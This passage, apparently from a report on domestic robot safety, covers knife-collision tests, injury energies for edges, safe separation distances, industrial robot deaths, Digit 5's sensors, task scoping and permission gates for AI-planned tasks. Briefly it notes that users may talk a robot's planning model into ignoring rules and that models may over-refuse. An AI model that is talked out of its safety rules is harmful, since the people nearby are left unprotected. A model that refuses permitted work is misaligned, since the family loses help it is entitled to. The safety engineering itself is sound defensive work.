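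The researchers then switched on collision detection. When the joint sensors registered an unexpected force, the software stopped the arm and let it go slack. The knife now went in less than a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm), and in some other tests it did no visible damage. After further trials on a dead pig's leg, Haddadin tested the system on his own arm, and only the fastest stab, at 0.75 m/s, scratched the skin.

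A hard blow to the head is over within 4 to 10 milliseconds, according to Haddadin (2008), which is too quick for collision detection to help. Soft tissue gives way more slowly. A knife moving at 0.25 m/s takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 6 mm, so the robot has time to react.

The scratch on Haddadin's arm is weaker evidence than it looks. He was one volunteer who expected the contact, and he held his arm in the air, where it could move away, unlike a hand resting on a chopping board. Silicone also lacks skin's tough outer layer, so penetration depths measured in it are a rough guide at best.

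A more basic problem is that, according to Live Science, the method can't distinguish slicing a tomato from hitting something that has rolled onto the board. During chopping, the software has to tolerate at least the force of the cut, which is more than enough to cut a finger. The detection could be very sensitive while the robot carries the knife and less sensitive over the board, but that is where a child trying to help is most likely to put a hand.

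SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, describes a robot called Sashimi-Bot that slices salmon with a knife held in a robot hand. A sensor on the knife registers resistance and detects when the blade reaches the cutting board. A robot could perhaps learn to recognise a finger with the same kind of sensor, but it would do so only after the blade had touched the finger.

### Forks, tin lids and other edges

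Most kitchen edges are duller than a knife, but a robot carrying a baking tray or an open tin still concentrates its force on a narrow line. Tests on pigs' feet now give some idea of how much force skin can withstand from such edges.

In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights with edged tips onto the small claws of pigs' feet, which stood in for trapped fingers. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) then used a pendulum to strike feet that were free to swing away. Both studies tested head-on blows. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues added 1,080 glancing blows at 1 to 2 m/s and converted the results of all three studies into energies.

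In the glancing tests, the skin showed no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 joules for a bare metal edge, 1.10 joules for a sheet 1.6 mm thick and 2.68 joules for a wedge. Head-on blows did damage at less than half the energy. The paws also suffered more injuries when the researchers made the struck arm heavier, because a heavy arm recoils less.

To convert these energies to speeds, suppose the home robot holds a 200 g object. By the specification's rule of thumb, the arm then has an effective mass of 5.2 kg, so it carries 0.78 joules at 0.55 m/s and half that at 0.39 m/s. The limit for a blunt impact on a free hand was about 1.4 m/s, so a bare edge that might strike a hand head-on should move at less than a third of that speed.

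Even this speed may be too fast. The gentlest blow tested with the edge carried about 0.72 joules, only just below the threshold of 0.78, and Kirschner and colleagues say the edge needs further tests at lower energies. They also expect human skin to be no tougher than a pig's. The metal edges were unsharpened, so the results don't show that a kitchen knife would be safe at this speed.

They are still much better than what designers had before. In their survey, Haddadin and colleagues reported that about 100 joules is enough to scrape the skin, which is more than a hundred times the energy at which the edge began to damage the paws.

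The pig data can be used to set speed limits for moderately sharp tools. In a test with a screwdriver, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues chose a posture in which the arm had a low effective mass, looked up the highest speed at which the tool should leave only an imprint on the skin, and ran the robot at that speed. A home robot could carry forks and baking trays in the same way. The method doesn't work for a sharp knife, which would do more than leave an imprint at any useful speed.

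### Replacing the knife, the flame and the scald

If the blade can't be made safe, the designer can ask whether the robot needs to hold it. A family that asks for chopped carrots may not mind how the robot cuts them.

A robot that cooks with pre-cut vegetables doesn't need a knife, because a factory has already cut them on guarded machines. Pre-cut vegetables cost more and spoil sooner. The robot still has to open the bag, but it can tear a notched one without scissors.

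A closed food processor keeps the blade inside a bowl, and a switch stops the motor from running unless the lid is locked. The bowl is a passive control, and the switch is an active one but is much simpler than a camera and a neural network. The robot only has to drop in the carrots and press a button, which needs little force and no sharp edge near anyone. The processor cuts less evenly and can't take a whole squash. The blade is still sharp when someone lifts it out for washing, so the robot should remove and wash it, holding it by its plastic hub.

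A third option is to hinge the knife to the chopping board, like the arm of an old paper cutter. The robot lifts the handle and presses it down. The blade can't leave the board, so it can't cut anyone elsewhere in the kitchen. The hinged knife makes neater slices than the processor, but it can still cut a hand on the board unless it has a guard.

A sheath that opens only over the cutting board comes closer to an ordinary knife. A peg on the board could push back a spring latch to let the blade slide out. By Hendershot's definitions, this is an active control because it has moving parts, even though it needs no software. Food scraps will get into the latch, and a latch that jams open is worse than no latch because people will trust it.

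The case for a real knife is its versatility. *One-Shot Demonstration for Slicing and Cutting Everyday Food Items* (Liu, 2025) describes a robot that uses learned knife skills to cut foods it has not encountered before. Matching that without a knife would take many separate slicers, peelers and chippers. This is a strong argument for using a knife in a restaurant kitchen, but a household that mostly wants onions and carrots for soup needs only one or two of those machines.

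Some sources of heat are easier to replace with safer ones. An induction hob heats the pan directly through a magnetic field, so it has no flame to set a tea towel alight and no gas to leak. It works only with magnetic pans, the glass under a hot pan stays hot for a while, and the soup gets just as hot as on a gas stove. The pan can also still burn someone. In one of the tasks that Zhu and colleagues set their robots, the robot moves a heated pan onto a wooden board, and the user then says "Put the pan in my hands." An insulated carrier around the pan would help here, with a handle that could be made to fit the robot's ledge and hook.

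Hot tap water is even easier to make safer. Hendershot cites the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which reported that burns from household hot water sent 300 young children to emergency rooms every day and recommended a maximum of 125°F (about 52°C). If the family sets its water heater to that temperature, a robot filling a basin can't get hotter water from the tap, whatever its software does. The robot remains almost as useful, because it can still boil water in a pan for cooking.

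### Tools that fit and tools that don't

A maker can try to enforce these choices with a tool changer, a coupling at the end of the arm that accepts only approved tools, each fitted with a matching plate. The maker could supply a ladle, a brush and a pan carrier, but no knife.

The coupling doesn't protect anyone if one of the approved tools is a general-purpose gripper, because the robot can use it to pick up any knife in the house. Restricting how wide the fingers open doesn't help much, since a knife's handle is about as thick as a pan's. Leaving out the gripper would work, but then the robot couldn't pick up toys or load a dishwasher.

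The maker can also put an electronic tag in each approved tool and program the robot not to move unless it detects one. This active control fails if someone copies the tag or tapes a knife to an approved ladle. The tool changer only makes deliberate misuse more difficult. It is better at preventing ordinary mistakes, such as picking up a bread knife instead of a spatula.

A weak gripper gives more protection than a tag. Carrying a 200 g knife takes less than 5 N per finger, and a gripper whose squeeze is limited to 10 N can carry about 400 g. If the tip of the knife meets resistance, the handle starts to slide through the fingers at about 10 N, far below the average of 76.5 N needed to stab through bare skin. The gripper can also pick up toys, socks and cutlery, but it can't chop with a knife or hold a full saucepan, so the pan needs its own carrier on the other arm. A light grip doesn't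 prevent slicing cuts, and it makes the robot more likely to drop the knife.

Industrial robots have used a related device for years, a flange that breaks away when the force on the tool becomes too high. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger tested a 54 kg KUKA robot with such a flange. In a collision, only the flange and tool, 1.4 kg together, took part in the impact, and the robot scored lower on the head-injury index than a much lighter arm without the flange. A breakaway knife mount would limit the depth of a stab in the same way, but it would have to hold firm while cutting a carrot, so it couldn't be nearly as weak as the light gripper.

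### Chopping and handing over a knife

The home robot's two knife jobs fare very differently under these options.

| Option | Chopping vegetables | Giving someone a knife |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-cut ingredients | Works, at a higher price | Removes some reasons to ask for one |
| Closed food processor | Works for most vegetables | Removes some reasons to ask for one |
| Knife hinged to the board | Works, but needs a guard for hands | Impossible, as the knife can't leave the board |
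| Knife in a locked sheath | Exposes the blade over the board | Works if the person opens the sheath |
| Bare knife with a light grip | Too weak to chop | Limits stabs but not cuts |
| Bare knife with collision detection | Can't tell food from fingers | Makes a stab shallower |

The robot can still do most of the chopping with a food processor, which has no exposed blade while it runs. The family buys squash pre-cut, since the robot's deliberately weak arm couldn't have cut it anyway. They lose neat slices and spend some extra money.

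A robot cannot hand over a bare knife in an inherently safe way. The person wants a sharp knife, so a blunt substitute won't do, and any measure that leaves the edge uncovered only makes an injury shallower or less likely. Models that refuse to hand over a knife may be overcautious about many things, but the limits of the hardware partly justify this refusal.

The robot can still bring the knife in a closed sheath. If the knife is stored in its sheath, the robot never has to touch the blade. The person opens the latch after the arm has moved away, which takes an extra second or two. The latch should be too stiff or awkward for a four-year-old to open, because an adult may put the sheathed knife down and turn round. Once the person takes the knife out, the danger is the same as with any kitchen knife in a person's hand, a risk the family had already accepted before buying a robot.

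Tidying is harder to preserve if the robot must never handle bare blades. Someone will leave a dirty knife on the counter without its sheath, and the robot will have to leave it there and tell the family. The maker could allow an exception for the light gripper, at low speed and with sensitive collision detection, when the cameras detect nobody in the kitchen. That would make the robot more useful after dinner, but safety would again depend on the cameras detecting a child.

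## Arranging the workspace

Factories usually protect people from robots by keeping them apart, which works as long as nobody has a reason to enter the robot's area. The robot works inside a fence, and opening the gate cuts its power. Its arm can be as heavy, fast and sharp as the job requires, because nobody should be within its reach.

### Why people climb in

The first known case of a robot killing a person occurred on 25 January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. One-ton robotic carts normally did this job, but the automated inventory system had a fault that day, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026). The carts were still running, and one struck Williams from behind and crushed him. Half an hour passed before anyone found his body.

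A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family said the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, which had not sent Williams to Litton's training and had let him enter the rack without locking off the power. The courts refused because Litton had already settled with the family. Litton was relying on training and locking off the power, which are procedural controls and did not protect Williams when Ford skipped them.

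Barriers did not prevent the next two deaths that Posch describes. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, jumped over a safety fence to fix a robot arm. Unhooking the fence would have cut the power. Urada accidentally activated the arm, and it crushed him in front of colleagues who did not know how to turn it off. In 1984 an American die-casting operator, who had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, crossed a safety rail to clean scrap metal off the floor. He was crushed by the back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe.

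All three men went in to do a job the robot had left undone or could not do. People have many more reasons to enter a kitchen, such as getting a drink from the fridge or feeding the cat. Before putting up a barrier, the designer should ask why anyone would cross it and remove the reason where possible. For example, moving the fridge outside the robot's area may prevent more crossings than a higher gate.

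### Closed doors and short arms

The home robot's simplest barrier is the kitchen door, which is a passive control. A switch on the door adds a simple active control by cutting power to the arms when someone opens the door. The switch can't detect a child who was already under the table when the door closed. Factories often deal with this problem by requiring the last person out to look around and press a reset button, which is a procedural control again.

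Separation in time means that the robot does its dangerous work when nobody is there. It could chop vegetables while the family is out, put them in the fridge and lock the knife away before anyone comes home. The robot could then still make the neat slices that a food processor can't. Pets usually stay at home, though, so this wouldn't protect them. Nobody would be there to notice a pan boiling dry or a tea towel starting to smoulder either, so the method suits chopping much better than frying.

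Limiting the robot's reach works whether or not anyone is home. If mechanical stops keep its hands below 1.5 m, the robot can still use the counter, the stove and the lower cupboards. Most adults can reach a shelf at 1.8 m, but the robot and a four-year-old can't. If the family keeps bleach, medicines and the sharpest knives there, the robot can't take them down even if it is told to or its software fails. The drawback is that the robot also can't put shopping away there.

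### Gaps that are too small

Collisions are most dangerous at trapping points, where a wall or worktop keeps the person from recoiling. The designer can remove many of these points by making each gap either too narrow for a body part to enter or wide enough to hold that part even when the robot is at its closest. A gap of half a metre is enough for most adults' bodies, and about 10 cm is enough for a hand.

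On the home robot, a gripper that hangs 12 cm below the forearm would keep the forearm clear of a hand lying on the counter. The fingertips could still press on that hand, because they have to reach the counter to wipe it. A stop in the elbow can prevent the upper arm and forearm from closing on someone's fingers.

The base is harder to deal with because it creates a new trapping point wherever the robot passes a wall or an open dishwasher, whereas a fixed machine's trapping points stay the same. A robot 60 cm wide driving down the middle of a 1 m hallway leaves 20 cm on each side. Keeping to one wall leaves at most 40 cm on the other side, which is still too little for an adult. The robot should wait until the hallway is empty before driving through, and park only where people have room to get past.

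### How far away is far enough

A robot needs sensors to wait for an empty hallway, and sensors can also replace the fence in other places. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* examines three arrangements for one job, fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage. The first keeps people out with a conventional set-up, the second uses fixed sensors around the workspace, and the third has a safety zone that moves with the robot. A home robot that drives from room to room would normally need a moving zone.

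The size of the zone is the protective separation distance, the gap a robot must keep so that it can stop before a person reaches it. In a slightly condensed form, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + A.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s is the time it then takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. The person keeps walking during both periods, but the robot moves at full speed only during the first. A allows for the person's reach and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

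Suppose an adult walks at 1.6 m/s towards a home robot that is moving at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s, covering 0.15 m as it brakes, and the allowances come to 0.2 m. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m and the robot 0.10 m before it brakes, so

S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m.

More than half of this is the person's own movement, which the designer can't control. In the table, only one condition changes at a time. The slower robots are assumed to brake just as hard, so they stop sooner.

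| Condition | Protective distance |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.09 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m |
| Robot moves at 0.14 m/s | 0.44 m |
| Child runs towards it at 3 m/s | 1.65 m |
| Sensors find the trunk but not the arms (allowance of 0.7 m) | 1.59 m |
| Robot takes 1.5 s to react | 4.73 m |

The last row uses the shortest decision time of LEASH's default reviewing model, which is much too slow for this job. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that functional-safety standards require the distance to include worst-case software times and to take hardware faults into account, so the designer can't use a typical reaction time.

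Locating the person accurately matters more than locating the robot accurately. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives 0.1 mm as a typical error in a robot's position, which is small enough to ignore, but a coarse scan or a badly aligned sensor can get the person's position wrong. That study treated the person as a single rigid body, although engineers generally calculate the distance separately for each moving part of the robot and the person. The separate calculation is the right one in a kitchen, where a person's hands reach the robot before the rest of the body does.

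### Standing still in a narrow kitchen

Suppose a kitchen is 3 m long, with a door at one end and the stove halfway along. Someone in the doorway is 1.5 m from the middle of the stove, and the robot's body and elbow take up about 50 cm of that. The remaining 1 m is less than the 1.09 m the robot needs, so it would have to stop whenever anyone came in and stay still until they left. Food on the stove would burn in the meantime, so the stop would have to turn off the stove as well. A family would soon look for a way to switch the sensors off.

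Slowing down gradually is better than stopping dead. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* points out that a robot that slows as someone approaches can then stop sooner, which helps where people are only passing by. In a kitchen, people often stay near the robot, but at 0.14 m/s the home robot's arm already meets the limit for a blunt impact on an adult's face that is free to move. At that speed, it doesn't have to keep its distance while holding a wooden spoon or a sponge, provided it is also too weak to crush a hand. It needs the full separation only when it is moving fast or holding something sharp or hot.

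Stopping the robot does little to make a sharp or hot object safer. A pan of soup stays hot when the arm is still, and a child can pull it down. The robot should put the pan somewhere safe before the child arrives. If reacting takes 0.1 s and moving the pan takes 3 s, an adult walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 5 m, so the robot would have to detect the person before they reached the kitchen.

Warehouses have a similar problem with autonomous forklifts. The chipmaker NVIDIA says that a forklift inside a trailer can crawl or stop because its sensors mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles. Its remedy is to mount cameras on the building. When the cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, the system mutes the forklift's onboard protection. It turns the protection back on when a worker steps into the area, or when a failed light or a cloud of steam makes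 the cameras unreliable.

NVIDIA concludes that safety and productivity are "no longer in tension", but it gives no figures for how often the cameras miss someone. If they do miss someone, both protections fail, because the forklift's own sensors are off at that moment. A home robot could use a hallway camera more cautiously, for early warning that someone is coming, and leave its own sensors on. The family would have to accept a camera in the hallway, and steam from the kitchen could interfere with sensing.

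### Digit comes out from behind the plexiglass

Agility Robotics is trying to replace fences with sensors on Digit, a humanoid that moves bins and parts in factories and warehouses. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit's protection developed. At first Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if the two lost contact. Next, it added an onboard safety computer, separate from the main control system, with a controlled stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over, because a legged robot can't simply be switched off. Agility decided that this still didn't protect people nearby well enough, so every Digit it had deployed by then worked behind physical barriers.

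The company unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and plans to ship it in 2027. This model has no barrier. It detects people with sensors and AI software, and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to a press release quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). In a promotional video described in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves, a protection that the Williams family said the Ford machine lacked.

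Digit's safeguards have moved down Hendershot's ranking. A plexiglass enclosure is a passive control, while detecting a person and sitting down is an active one that depends on sensors, software, motors and a charged battery. The reason for the change is largely commercial. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each needs a 10 by 20 plexiglass enclosure. If he means feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

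That is a real drawback, and a wall around each robot also keeps it from moving freely around the building. But a warehouse could also separate robots from people by giving the robots their own aisles or their own shift, and the designer should record why those options won't work.

The best safety argument for Digit 5's sensors comes from the deaths of 1981 and 1984. A fence cannot protect someone who has already climbed over it, but a robot that detects people can still stop. Sensors would therefore be useful even inside a fence.

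It is unclear how well Digit 5 detects people. Agility Robotics says that safety AI needs measurable performance, but its technical account gives no detection rate, reaction time or stopping distance. The company advertises more than 65,000 hours of operation, which is good evidence that Digit can carry bins but almost no evidence that it can avoid people, because earlier models worked behind barriers. Digit's safety software was also still being inspected, a step required before an outside body could certify it, when NVIDIA announced its safety platform. NVIDIA supplies the computer that runs Digit's human detection.

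The time the robot takes to sit also matters. If it needs 2 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than 3 m before the robot is down, and someone who comes round a corner may be much closer than that. People can also trip over a seated robot.

Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the safety company FORT Robotics will supply a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. External sensors could help the robot detect what is around corners. The pendant helps only if the supervisor is watching the right robot.

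### When the person is the job

Diez says that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". Industrial work will improve the sensors and software, but it mostly involves trained adults who keep away from the robot, and many jobs in homes and hospitals require the robot to come close to people.

In a talk that Tech Briefs (2025) reported, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, distinguished "cooperative" safety, where a person and a robot can be in the same place without touching the same things, from "collaborative" safety, where they can touch the same object at the same time. Digit 5 is meant to achieve cooperative safety. Handing someone a knife or helping a person out of bed requires collaborative safety. Wise also saw a limit to separation in ordinary work. A humanoid is useful because it touches things, so a rule against touching anything interferes with its job.

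Agility Robotics expects to enter hospitals through back areas where trained employees work, and says homes will need far more advanced technology and more evidence. In a hospital storeroom, keeping robots apart from people can work much as it does in a warehouse. At the bedside, a robot that stayed 1.09 m from the patient could fetch a blanket but couldn't tuck it in.

The designer can still separate the patient from every hazard except the contact the task requires. The robot can lock its wheels, touch the patient only with padded forearms, and leave tools and hot drinks outside the room. It can also keep its full distance from everyone else, such as a visiting grandchild.

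Equipment in the room can do the most dangerous part of moving a person from a bed to a wheelchair, which is lifting them. The home robot is too weak to lift an adult, but it could fasten a sling to a hoist that runs on a ceiling track, and the track would carry the weight. Setting the bed and the wheelchair to the same height is better still for someone who can slide across a board between them. Raising a 70 kg person 40 cm above the mattress stores about 275 joules, which a fall would release. Keeping the rise to 2 cm limits this energy to at most about 14 joules.

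Stopping is also not always safe in care. A machine that freezes halfway through a lift leaves the person suspended, so it should instead lower them onto the bed, and a carer should be able to do this by hand if the power fails.

For people who can't move away, the designer should use the stricter clamping limits, because the robot could press someone in bed against the mattress or someone in a wheelchair against the backrest. A warning light is little help to people who can't get out of the way, or who have dementia and don't know what the light means.

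Small children can move away from the robot, but they may approach it instead because its flashing and beeping interest them. They also crawl under tables and stand against the robot's base, out of view of a camera at adult head height. The robot needs sensors near the floor and a skirt around the wheels that leaves a gap too small for fingers or paws.

Pets make sensing harder. A cat that walks through the kitchen all evening will keep stopping the robot, but a robot set to ignore anything small and low that moves would also ignore a crawling baby. Unless the sensors can tell them apart very reliably, the robot should slow down for both, and the family may have to shut the cat out while the robot cooks.

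### Rearranging the kitchen

Changing the storage is the cheapest change to the room. Besides using the high shelf, the family can keep sheathed knives in a drawer that closes and latches by itself, and store bleach and ammonia in separate cupboards if they must have both. The latch is a passive control only while the knife is in the drawer. Returning the knife to the drawer is a procedure, which people forget when they are tired.

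A fixed cooking station would work like a factory fence in the home. The robot drives into a bay with the hob and chopping board in front of it, and a 1 m high gate closes behind it. Opening the gate cuts power to the arms and the hob. The bay takes up about 1.5 square metres of floor, a large part of a small kitchen, because the gate must be beyond the reach of the robot's 70 cm arms and the arms need room to swing sideways. A family with a narrow kitchen would do better to close its door while the robot cooks. In a larger kitchen, the station lets people use the fridge and table during cooking, without needing a camera to detect them.

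The pan still has to leave the station. A serving hatch would let an adult lift it out from the other side, or the robot can carry it to the table in its closed carrier, along a route that avoids the play area and has no rugs or cables. At 0.5 m/s, a 4 m route takes 8 s. Moving the table 2 m closer to the station halves the time during which a child can run into the pan, and the only drawback is having to rearrange the room.

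The maker can't rearrange the family's furniture, and a landlord may not allow a ceiling track or a new gate. But the maker can sell the latch, the gate and the pan carrier with the robot, and build the robot so that it won't heat a pan outside a working station. It has less control over the route to the table, which may be clear on the day of installation and covered in toys a week later.

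## Restricting what tasks the robot can do

Task scoping is the choice of which jobs a robot can do at all. For example, a maker can decide that its robot will never carry a hot pan across a family's floor, even though it can't keep toys off that floor. 1X has limited the jobs of its soft home humanoid, NEO. The robot costs $20,000 and does simple jobs such as unloading the dishwasher and watering plants, according to Merritt (2026). 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

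NEO's limit on sharp objects seems to come from its software or from 1X's rules rather than from its hand. Dishwashers usually contain knives, and a hand that can lift out a fork can probably lift out a knife too. A buyer should ask whether the software or a rule sets the limit, because the two fail in different ways.

### Four ways to rule out a job

The strongest way to restrict a robot's tasks is to give it hardware that can't do them. The home robot's weak arm can't push a knife through a raw squash, whoever asks and whatever software it runs. This limit holds unless someone changes the motors or gears, or the robot gets the missing ability from somewhere else, such as an electric carving knife. A weak arm may also prevent harmless jobs, such as opening a stiff jar.

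The next strongest limit is a lock or a missing permission. The parents might keep the key to the knife drawer, or the stove might stay off until an adult enters a code. The lock has to be separate from the AI model that plans the robot's movements, because a user may be able to get that model to ignore a rule. People also weaken locks by leaving the drawer open or sharing the code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people tire of permission requests, and of users who grant too much access, both of which also happen with phone apps.

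A maker can also leave a skill out of the software. This strongly limits a factory robot that only repeats a program, but it does little to limit a robot that can combine its skills. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a humanoid with skills such as walking to a place, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen that was new to it, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away old cartons and fetched some medicine, without extra training. Nobody had programmed a specific skill for fetching medicine, and the same general skills would be enough to fetch a knife.

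Banning a task in the manual is the weakest limit because it depends on everyone in the house reading the manual, remembering it and obeying it, and young children will not do any of these.

### When the intended use is "anything you ask"

Machinery safety starts with a list of uses. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), from the draft of Europe's current machinery law, define intended use as use that follows the instructions, so the maker largely decides it by writing the manual. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the instructions that people will predictably try. For example, a parent with full hands might ask the robot to carry the baby, which is foreseeable misuse even if the manual forbids it.

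The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires makers to design machines to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, so a warning in the manual is a poor substitute for a limit that the maker could have built in.

But the maker of a robot that does "anything you ask" has no definite set of tasks to list. Kim and colleagues describe the tasks of such robots as effectively unbounded, which makes it infeasible to specify or test them all. For example, a robot with 10 skills that can each be applied to 50 objects in 20 places has 10,000 possible single steps and 100 million possible two-step sequences. Testing each sequence for one minute would take about 190 years.

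The regulation also prohibits the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour from making the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This restriction rules out almost nothing if the maker defines the task as "household help".

One solution is to define the scope by physical limits instead of jobs. For example, the maker could allow any job that involves no exposed blade, nothing hotter than 45°C and no load above 2 kg per arm. The designer can then assess the worst that could happen within those limits without knowing every job. This works well for hazards from the robot's body and tools, but it can miss hazards that come from where the robot puts things. A robot could create a fire risk by leaving a blanket on a space heater and still stay within all three limits.

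### Jobs that arrive after the sale

Updates and downloaded skills can add tasks that nobody considered in the original safety assessment. The European Union's regulation requires makers to assess the software updates they foresee at the time of sale. If someone later makes an unforeseen change that adds a hazard and calls for significant new protective measures, that person has to assess the machine again. Neither rule helps much if nobody notices that an update has changed the risk.

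*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an update that ordinary checks would miss. A new version of a robot's grasping module accepts the same inputs as the old one. After a failed grasp, the old version tried the same grip again with more force, while the new one tries a different grip. The rest of the robot's software still expects the old behaviour. The opposite change would be worse for a family, because a gripper that failed to close on a handle because a finger was in the way might start squeezing harder. A motor capped at 60 N would limit the squeeze with either version.

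Their remedy is to give each module a contract that lists, among other things, the hardware and permissions it needs. A module for handing things to people might need permission to work within 0.5 m of a person. If the robot has permission only to drive along corridors, checking the contract reveals the conflict before the robot sets off. In two collections of documented faults in robot software, checking the contracts predicted 10 of 32 faults in one and 10 of 16 in the other, while the simpler checks predicted at most 19% in either. But the faults it predicted were mainly conflicts over hardware and incompatible versions. Qin and colleagues call the part on permissions "forward-looking" because no documented faults yet support it.

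Another study by the same group, *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), tested ways to install updates on a simulated robot arm. The arm received six rounds of new versions of its skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Some versions were improvements, and others had deliberate faults, such as requests for wider permissions. One robot installed every version immediately. Another first checked each version for compatibility and tried it in a sandbox, a separate test environment. It then ran the new version alongside the old one without letting the new one control the arm, and it could restore the old version if problems appeared later.

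| Update policy | Final task success | Unsafe activations in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Check in stages | 67.4% | 0% |

In a separate test, the compatibility check alone blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions, including all six that requested wider permissions, and none of the 18 good ones. This is encouraging, but the staged robot did only about two percentage points better than the one that never updated, which is less than the variation between runs. More than half of the candidate versions were deliberately faulty, so the test doesn't show how useful real updates would be. It does show that task success is a poor measure of safety, because the robot with the highest score was also the most dangerous.

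### Permission for one pan

A permission is safer if it covers only the current job. This principle, called least privilege, comes from computer security. *SkillScope* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's classic version, in which a program gets only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), the ideal dates from 1975, but companies settled for giving people permissions by role because nobody could issue new ones for every task. An AI agent receives its tasks as text, so software can work out which permissions each task needs.

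*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a permission name the object, the allowed operation, any numerical limits, an expiry time and whose approval it needs. For the home robot, one might read: "Carry this pan from the stove to the table, at no more than 0.5 m/s, before 6:40 pm, with an adult's approval." In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026), such a permission lapses if the task or the object changes, the risk rises, or someone withdraws approval. So if a child tells the robot to bring the pan to the playroom instead, the robot needs a new permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that an agent get explicit authorization for any wider access, rather than inherit it from permissions granted at the start.

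The case for least privilege is somewhat weaker for robots than for software. *Empirical Evaluation* argues that nobody can misuse a permission that the system never issued, however capable the agent is. This is true of a password, because the software can't proceed without it. But a robot without permission to use the bread knife may still be able to pick it up, so locking the knife away is closer to withholding a password.

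Somebody also has to choose the permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites tests in which coding agents omitted permissions they needed and included unnecessary ones, and models directing other agents tended to grant too much. For jobs with blades or heat, the maker should therefore write the permissions in advance and let the model fill in only details such as which pan to use.

### Contracts for single tasks

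Obi and colleagues built a software gate that authorizes, rejects or defers requests, and writes a safety contract for each task it authorizes. A language model first checks each of the task, the surroundings and the user for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for any danger the finished job might leave behind. The software then matches each hazard to a human-written template that lists conditions for preventing it. Fixed rules make the final decision, so the language model can't approve a task on its own.

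The contract contains invariants, which must stay true throughout the task; guards, which must be true before a particular action; and abort conditions, which stop the task. For the soup, an invariant might require the pan to stay level. A guard might require the pan to be on the table before the gripper opens, and the task might abort if a child comes within 2 m. The software checks the plan against the contract before the arm moves, and a monitor checks again during the task.

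On 230 test requests, the gate accepted 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. Two earlier systems did worse on both counts. SELP accepted 85.5% of the safe requests and 26% of the unsafe ones, and RoboGuard accepted 74.7% and 39%. The gate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, but that test included no safe tasks, so a program that refused everything would have scored just as well. The gate was weak on ambiguous requests, asking for clarification only 28.3% of the time.

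These figures are evidence only for the gate. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts on a real robot and found them useful, but give no success rates. Two features would also cause trouble in a kitchen. When the gate finds a hazard with no template, it prompts the user to create one, which a parent may be too busy to do at dinner time. And when the monitor detects a violation, it halts the robot and rejects every later action, which could leave the arm holding hot soup within a child's reach. A contract for a hot pan should always let the robot put the pan down safely, even after the permission to carry it has expired.

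Checks before a task also seem easier to get right than checks during it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission layer placed between a robot's planning model and its skills. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions. When conditions changed during a task, unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. The layer detected 61.3% of violations during tasks, but the researchers had set the simulated detector to succeed about 60% of the time, so this figure is not evidence of how well real sensors would work.

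### Twelve household jobs

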